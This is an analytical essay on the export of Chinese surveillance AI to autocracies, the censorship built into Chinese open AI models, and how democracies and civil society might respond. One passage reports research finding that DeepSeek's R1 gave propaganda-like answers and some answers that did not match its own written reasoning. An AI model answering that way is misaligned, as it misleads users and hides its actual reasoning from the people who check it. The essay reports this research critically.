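Single cases cannot show whether Mauritius is typical. Beraja and three other economists looked for a general pattern in a working paper last revised in April 2025. They began with the sources behind a 2019 Carnegie Endowment report on AI surveillance, then searched company websites and news reports for further sales of facial-recognition AI. Software extracted the details of each deal, and research assistants checked them. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, involving 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. Most of the analysis covers the 100 largest economies.

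China might sell more surveillance AI to autocracies simply because it sells them more of everything. To rule this out, the economists compared surveillance AI with other advanced goods, such as robotics and genomics products. For each type of good they measured how much likelier China was to sell to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, allowing for the buyer's income and distance. They then subtracted the gap for the other goods from the gap for AI:

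(AI sales to autocracies and weak democracies − AI sales to mature democracies) − (the same difference for other advanced goods)

"Sales" here means the probability that China sells to a country at all. For the other goods, that probability differed by less than half a percentage point depending on the buyer's political system. For AI, the difference was about 22 percentage points larger. The same calculation with the United States as the seller gave a result close to zero.

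| Result from Beraja and colleagues | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Countries supplied, among the 100 largest economies | 83 | 57 |
| Deals with those countries | 238 | 211 |
| Extra probability of selling AI to autocracies and weak democracies | about 22 points | about zero |
| More AI sales to them in years of unrest | yes | none found |

Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years when they had more unrest. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation went with an increase of 7 to 10 percentage points in the probability of a deal that year. They found no increase in that probability before the unrest, which suggests that unrest leads governments to buy. They found no such pattern in mature democracies.

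This result is less certain than the finding about who buys. The simplest estimate misses the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, and the versions with more controls only just meet it. The measure of unrest, which comes from a database of news reports, is also very broad. It includes sanctions, investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as protests.

Elections became less fair in the autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese AI during unrest, but Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that the technology caused this. They suggest that a ruler who wants more control may buy cameras and undermine elections at the same time. Imports of American AI in similar circumstances were associated with a similar decline, though that estimate is less precise. This also suggests that the ruler's aims explain the decline better than who made the equipment.

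They also found that only one of 21 countries with high imports during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 with low imports. With so few countries, chance alone could produce that difference. The data also don't show how any buyer used its equipment, and some buyers were private companies. The study is good evidence that governments with a motive for repression seek out Chinese surveillance AI, but it can't show how much more repressive the technology made them.

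### What China gains

Weber gives several reasons, besides profit, why the Chinese Communist Party would want these exports. Autocrats who stay in power tend to be more willing than democratic leaders to form close security ties with Beijing. Foreign data can help with intelligence, propaganda and economic planning. Better-equipped foreign police can find Chinese dissidents abroad, and Thailand, for example, regularly hands such people over. Each country that adopts Chinese methods also makes them look more normal.

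The Party benefits from these sales, but those benefits may not be why the sales happen. Beraja and colleagues offer a more commercial explanation. In earlier work, they found that Chinese companies with police contracts at home gained access to valuable government data, developed new products and became more likely to export. These companies might sell to autocracies without any instruction from Beijing. The economists could not test whether the state subsidises those sales as foreign policy.

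A 2017 law obliges Chinese companies to cooperate with the intelligence services, and Weber concludes that the data they collect overseas will be available to the Party. This includes data from consumer apps such as TikTok, which reach users abroad without any foreign government buying them. Under the law, Beijing could demand the data from a Safe City, but evidence that any has been transferred is harder to find. Kerley mentions a back door "recently observed" in a Pakistani police database, but the newspaper article she cites reports it as an accusation against Huawei in a lawsuit.

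### Chinese AI models abroad

AI models could carry Chinese censorship to people whose governments have bought nothing from China. Chinese open models have built-in censorship of subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and in October 2025 Kerley wrote that the models' worldwide popularity would increase its effect. She added that the restrictions had tightened since DeepSeek's release that January.

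Kerley was right about the popularity of Chinese AI models. Three Chinese developers were among the ten most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, throughout the second half of 2025, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*. Nine of the 15 best open models in one independent ranking were Chinese, and the strongest open models were still Chinese at the end of 2026. Many users told critics of the models' censorship that they did not care about it. A business that wants a chatbot to answer questions about late deliveries has little reason to ask it about political topics such as Taiwan.

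Refusals are only a small part of the censorship. Researchers at the University of Southern California put more than 600 politically sensitive questions to DeepSeek's R1 model, and fewer than 2 per cent produced no answer. More than 11 per cent of the answers did not match the question or the model's own written reasoning. One of the researchers, Siyi Zhou, told ChinaFile that propaganda-like answers were more common than refusals. They are probably also more effective, because a user who gets a refusal knows that something is missing.

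How much of DeepSeek's censorship reaches users abroad depends on how they run the model. DeepSeek's app and website apply most of the restrictions, and the company stores their users' data in China. But anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer, which avoids many of the restrictions and sends nothing to DeepSeek. Some bias remains because it comes from the model's training. Within weeks of R1's launch, the American company Perplexity released a version it said it had modified to remove the censorship.

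An AI model that repeats Beijing's views on Taiwan spreads propaganda, but a foreign government cannot use it to control its own citizens unless that government adapts the model to its own list of forbidden subjects. Kerley expects the rush to build national AI systems to give autocrats the opportunity to do this. Weber thinks Chinese companies could conceivably advise governments such as those of Burma, Venezuela or Cuba on how to do it.

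### Whether China is the right focus

Much of this evidence suggests that the buyers' own demand drives the exports. Autocracies and weak democracies facing unrest seek surveillance technology, mainly from China, though they can also buy it elsewhere. Weber said at the Hoover Institution that authoritarian governments will use whatever is cheap and works, including open-source tools.

American companies also supply surveillance technology. They made almost as many of the deals in the trade study as Chinese companies did, although more of their customers were mature democracies. In October 2025 Kerley cited an investigation that had revealed a long history of US companies supplying "the building blocks" of China's own surveillance state. The two industries are still connected. Weber notes that the AI video search Lenovo announced in November 2024 that it would bring to Barcelona ran on software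 from the American company Nvidia.

Democracies also misuse these technologies at home. The *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology* (2026), by the British campaign group Privacy International, concludes that states are using them in ways that erode human rights "in both democratic and authoritarian contexts". Its country examples include facial recognition in the United Kingdom and Brazil, and spyware in Poland, Greece and US immigration enforcement. Other governments can also cite such practices as precedents. When the Mauritian communications regulator proposed in 2021 to decrypt and archive the country's social media traffic, it compared the plan to measures in Germany, the United Kingdom, France and India, Kasenally reports. None of those countries had gone so far, and the regulator shelved the plan after a public outcry.

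Weber accepts that all the technologies in his report can be abused no matter where companies develop them. He focuses on China because a state without checks on its power is more likely to try out repressive uses and make them routine. This is a good reason to study China as the place where methods of control begin, but it is less useful for predicting which countries will adopt them.

Kerley accepts much of this. She wrote in 2022 that secret contracts and a lack of public consultation were also problems with vendors from democracies, and that weak institutions made every risk worse. In her 2025 essay for Tech Policy Press, she argued that digital authoritarianism involves more than which country makes the equipment. She still treats China as the leading model, and most of her examples of exported control are Chinese.

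The supplier's nationality matters most for the risk that data will reach a foreign state, but China is not the only country that poses this risk. According to Kasenally, India, with the Mauritian government's permission, intercepted traffic on one of Mauritius's undersea internet cables because it feared Chinese spying through Huawei's equipment.

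## How Kerley and the report say democracies should respond

Weber's report ends with seven recommendations, most of them for governments. Kerley's October 2025 essay gives the main role to civil society, meaning organisations independent of the state and of business. Weber and Kerley both call on democracies to develop technology that respects people's rights.

Weber concedes that it is "very difficult if not impossible" to keep non-military technology from crossing borders. Autocrats who buy from China avoid the few export controls that bind Western vendors. He therefore mostly recommends ways to limit the harm and give buyers an alternative.

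### Weber's seven recommendations

Weber first proposes a single platform for tracking exports of Chinese surveillance technology, which researchers would update regularly so that they can follow a project after the sale. Several research centres already map these exports, but each keeps its own records, so a journalist may have to search dozens of websites, and many centres have not updated their records for some time. Like the existing counts of exports, the platform would not show how the police use the equipment unless people in the buying country report it.

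Two of Weber's recommendations would limit data and AI within democracies. The first is to ban real-time police access to brain data and to the personal data that virtual-reality systems collect. Few people own such devices, so legislators could act before any police force relies on the data. The second is to control data fusion and make AI systems transparent enough for people to detect bias and hold the systems' builders and users responsible. The controls on fusion would probably matter most, for the reason Kerley gave in her essay on smart cities.

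Weber also asks governments to promote technology with privacy built into its design. Under the European Central Bank's plan for a digital euro, two people near each other could pay from phone to phone offline, with the anonymity of cash. For online payments, the plan replaces names with pseudonyms, which offer weaker protection because anyone who can match them to the names can identify the users. China's e-CNY also has an offline option, but Weber found little information about how it would keep users anonymous.

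Federated learning is a way to train AI on data that stay where they are. Suppose ten hospitals want a model that recognises a disease in scans. Each hospital trains its own copy of the model on its own scans and sends a server only the changes to the model's internal numbers. The server averages the changes and returns an improved model for the next round. There is no central store of scans for officials to search. But the finished model can still do harm, since police could train facial recognition this way and use it at protests. Kerley asked the Hoover Institution panel whether federated learning could make new technologies less useful for authoritarian purposes, but neither Weber nor Mok addressed the question directly.

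Weber also advises rights groups in repressive countries to move quickly to quantum-resistant encryption, because security services may already be storing their messages. The new methods are less tested than the old ones, so services such as the messaging app Signal layer one over the other, and an eavesdropper has to break both to read a message. If someone finds a flaw in the new method, the old one still keeps out anyone without a powerful quantum computer. In February 2025 Weber listed WhatsApp, Gmail and Proton Mail among the services that were still exposed. Switching to quantum-resistant encryption may be his most practical recommendation, because a small group can change its messaging app without waiting for a government to act.

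He wants governments to refuse to put back doors into the new encryption and to slow China's progress towards a code-breaking quantum computer. Several members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls, already restrict sales of certain quantum computers. These controls are more likely to work than controls on cameras, because far fewer companies make quantum computers. But they can only delay a country with a large research programme of its own.

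### The contest over technical standards

Finally, Weber recommends that democracies take part in the bodies that write technical standards, the shared specifications that let products from different makers work together. If a standard for smart cities is designed around every camera sending faces to a central database, manufacturers will build that feature in, and cities will get it whether or not they want it. Weber's own example is a Chinese proposal for virtual worlds that would link each user's presence to their real identity, occupation and social media accounts.

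At the Hoover Institution, Mok distinguished open engineering bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, where anyone can take part and specialists work out standards from the bottom up, from intergovernmental bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency where states are in charge. China has become more active in both over the past twenty years. Mok said China was also trying to move work from the open bodies to the intergovernmental ones, where friendly governments can help it get the outcome it wants. It presents its proposals as ways to make networks safer and help police fight crime, which appeals to governments struggling with online fraud.

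At the panel, Kerley raised the best-known case, "New IP", a proposal that would have increased central state control over the internet. It failed a few years ago, so opposition in these bodies can work. Mok wants democracies to put more resources into the open bodies and resist efforts to move their work elsewhere.

Taking part in negotiations does not guarantee democracies a good result. Kerley pointed to the new UN convention against cybercrime, whose vague provisions could let governments treat online criticism as a crime. Weber agreed that the outcome was poor, but said the text would probably have been worse if democratic countries had not taken part. Nobody can check that claim, and taking part has made it harder for those democracies to disown the convention.

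### Kerley's case for civil society

Kerley argues that technologies people once expected to spread power have also created new ways to concentrate it. Whoever controls news feeds, official databases and payment systems can decide what people read and which services they receive. A rival centralised system run by a democracy would keep that control in place, and the next government could misuse it. No single system could serve all the beliefs and values in a free society either, and Kerley cites Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital ambassador, for the view that this variety is a strength. She concludes that the response must be "diffuse, agile, and deeply rooted" in the societies under threat.

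At the Hoover panel, Weber, by contrast, described tools such as Signal as "small islands" of democratic technology and called for a "more holistic system". Kerley had used "holistic" six months earlier to describe China's system. Their views are compatible if many independent tools can work together without a single owner. But a mayor who wants to cut crime can still buy a complete package from Huawei, and Kerley's approach offers no equally convenient product.

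Kerley identifies three aims for civil society: breaking through censorship, holding governments to account for the technology they use, and building tools that strengthen citizens. For the first, she gives the example of activists in Iran who use satellite links to get information to people. A government that filters cables and phone networks cannot filter a satellite signal in the same way.

The most detailed example of tool-building comes from Brazil. In *Leveraging AI for Democracy*, by Kerley, Miller and Campagnucci (2024), Campagnucci describes the work of Open Knowledge Brasil, a transparency group. Its Serenata de Amor project, launched in 2016, checked the expenses of members of Congress. Volunteers extracted figures from images of receipts, and software compared each claim with past spending in the same category, so that an unusually expensive meal would stand out. After public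 pressure, Congress began publishing the data in a more usable form.

People across Brazil wanted to copy the project for their city councils but couldn't, because most cities don't publish spending data that software can readily use. In 2021 the group turned to the official gazettes in which cities announce contracts and new laws, often in long PDF files. Volunteers wrote programs to extract the text, and by October 2024 the new project, Querido Diário, covered more than 410 cities, home to 30 per cent of Brazil's population. A language model could then help a resident find out which company a city had hired to clean a river and whether the contract had become more expensive.

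Campagnucci warns that lawyers and other specialists have to check the results, and their time may cost more than the technology. Donors are reluctant to pay for this unglamorous work, and cloud services usually charge in dollars. Language models have improved since 2024, which has probably reduced some of the labour, but someone still has to verify an accusation of corruption before publishing it. In the same collection, Kerley advises groups not to adopt AI just because it is fashionable. One group at her workshop used graph algorithms, a simpler technique that can trace links between officials and companies, to find corruption in public purchasing.

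### Belgrade and the Philippines

The campaign against facial recognition in Belgrade shows how much a small group can do to hold a government to account. In early 2019, Serbian officials announced plans for 1,000 Huawei cameras with face and number-plate recognition. In *Starting the Debate on Facial Recognition*, Krivokapić (2022) recounts that the authorities denied many information requests from his digital rights group, the SHARE Foundation. The group found technical details in a case study on Huawei's website, and the page disappeared the day after the group publicised it.

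SHARE then asked residents to report where the cameras were. The resulting map was very different from the short list the police had published. In late summer 2021, SHARE discovered that the Interior Ministry was about to close a little-noticed consultation on a police law that would have permitted mass biometric surveillance. SHARE alerted members of the European Parliament and rights organisations, and within two days the government withdrew the draft.

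The timing also helped the campaign. Serbia was preparing for national elections, and President Aleksandar Vučić explained the withdrawal by saying that the political moment was wrong, according to Global Voices. The government later withdrew a second draft after more protest. SHARE had helped deny the police a legal basis for mass biometric surveillance, but the government kept installing cameras. By November 2022 it had put up thousands of a planned 8,000 or so across the country, the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL (2022) reported, though it maintained that it was not yet using facial-recognition software.

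Weber told the Hoover Institution audience about two cancelled smart-city projects in the Philippines. An opposition senator raised one of them in parliament, and it was dropped on national security grounds. The military stopped the other because it was in a strategic location in the north. Security arguments can persuade people who care little about privacy, but they would not have stopped a friendly country from selling the same system. Weber concluded that opposition politicians in partly open countries can achieve a lot, and he described a meeting where politicians from South-East Asia shared their experience. He also praised the parliamentary debate in Mauritius, although the government there installed the cameras anyway.

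Public bodies could use contract rules to catch such projects earlier. Kerley's 2023 report on the Buenos Aires workshop suggests requiring auditable, open-source code that works with other suppliers' products, which would make it easier for a city to change vendor. Governments could also penalise companies whose products support digital repression abroad. These ideas connect the two programmes because only governments can set the rules, while civil society can supply technical knowledge and check that officials follow them. Some participants, one of whom said that "not everything needs to be a dataset", wanted public bodies to consider not collecting the data at all.

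### Defence and offence

An audience member at the Hoover Institution objected that Weber's steps were defensive and included nothing to prevent or roll back repression in authoritarian countries. That is largely true, apart from the export controls on quantum computers. Weber called it a good point. He suggested winning market share for democratic alternatives and giving people tools to get around censorship, and said that beyond this he "wouldn't know".

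Tools against censorship help only people who want to use them. Mok observed that many people in China have stopped trying to get past the firewall. Weber thought people cared most about nearby events, such as a local environmental disaster, and much less about politics in Germany or on the American West Coast. A tool that opens foreign websites is of little use to them if nobody outside China covers the disaster. According to the Global Digital Policy Incubator, participants in the 2024 Stanford workshop suggested building such tools into ordinary browsers and apps. People would then have them without seeking them out, and a government might hesitate to block software that so many people use.

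Mok answered that defence might be the best offence, provided that democracies kept to their own values. He worried that they were "acting more and more like authoritarians", above all by seeking access to encrypted messages. Governments alarmed by online fraud want the police to have a key, but Mok warned that criminals would soon get it too. Weber exaggerated in saying that Britain had "basically banned" end-to-end encryption, since people there could still use Signal and WhatsApp. Mok added that the United States had come to support encryption only after Chinese hackers broke into its phone networks, and that its motive was security more than privacy.

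The example democracies set matters more in swing states than in China. Opponents of decryption in those states have a harder case to make if their government can cite a democracy's example, as the Mauritian regulator did. A good example from Britain is unlikely to stop the Chinese government from reading its citizens' messages.

### The loss of funding

Much of this work has relied on American money. Weber noted at the Hoover panel that the US government had helped finance Signal and the anonymity network Tor in their early days. In April 2025, Mok said that some US funding for anti-censorship tools was no longer available. In July, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) named the decline in digital rights funding as one of three fundamental shifts behind the threats to digital democracy.

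The money had not returned by 2026. In *Testing the Limits* (2026), a Forum publication, Sheives, Cooley and colleagues report that the United States and some European countries have "dramatically reduced" their funding for democracy and human rights. More governments are also restricting the foreign money local groups can receive. Chinese pressure led to the cancellation of the 2026 RightsCon, a large digital rights conference, so activists also lost a place to meet. American groups that build technology for democracy at home were still suffering from federal cuts in early 2026, according to the National Civic Review's *Curating the Curators* (2026).

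Kerley responds that the need for civil society is growing. That is a good reason to fund these groups but doesn't show that they can manage without the money. Her employer makes grants to such groups, so it has a stake in the argument. The cuts also expose a problem with her call for locally rooted work, because many of the groups best placed to do it have depended on foreign donors. Sheives and colleagues expect local groups and other international supporters to carry more of the burden.

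### Whether AI also helps activists

Cheaper AI could make up for some of the lost money. Feldstein and Joshi argue that AI has helped both repressive governments and their opponents, though by their figures the average country's digital repression score rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. They call AI a big factor in that rise because falling costs have let poorer states afford surveillance. As evidence that AI has also helped opponents, they cite Hungary, where exposing corruption and opening channels outside the state-controlled media helped remove a powerful incumbent, and Nepal and Bangladesh, where young protesters forced leaders from office. Those protesters organised with smartphones and social media, so their success is weak evidence about AI.

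Kerley and colleagues report a more direct example from Kenya, where activists built one AI tool to explain a tax bill and another about corrupt politicians during protests against the bill in 2024. AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, can now do much more. Gladstein (2026) writes in *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* that dissidents can spend ten or a hundred dollars to create complex products that used to cost ten thousand or more. He is describing a programme run by his own organisation, the Human Rights Foundation, so this is an advocate's estimate. An agent that handles a dissident's contacts and plans is also a security risk, especially if it runs on a company's servers. Gladstein hopes that activists will run models on their own devices, and notes that by May 2026 an iPhone could run a simple chatbot this way.

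Even if the tools cost the same for everyone, a police force already has camera footage and phone records to feed into them, while activists have to find their data. Brazilian volunteers could search city contracts because the cities published them. In a country that publishes very little, activists have to rely much more on leaks such as the Geedge documents.
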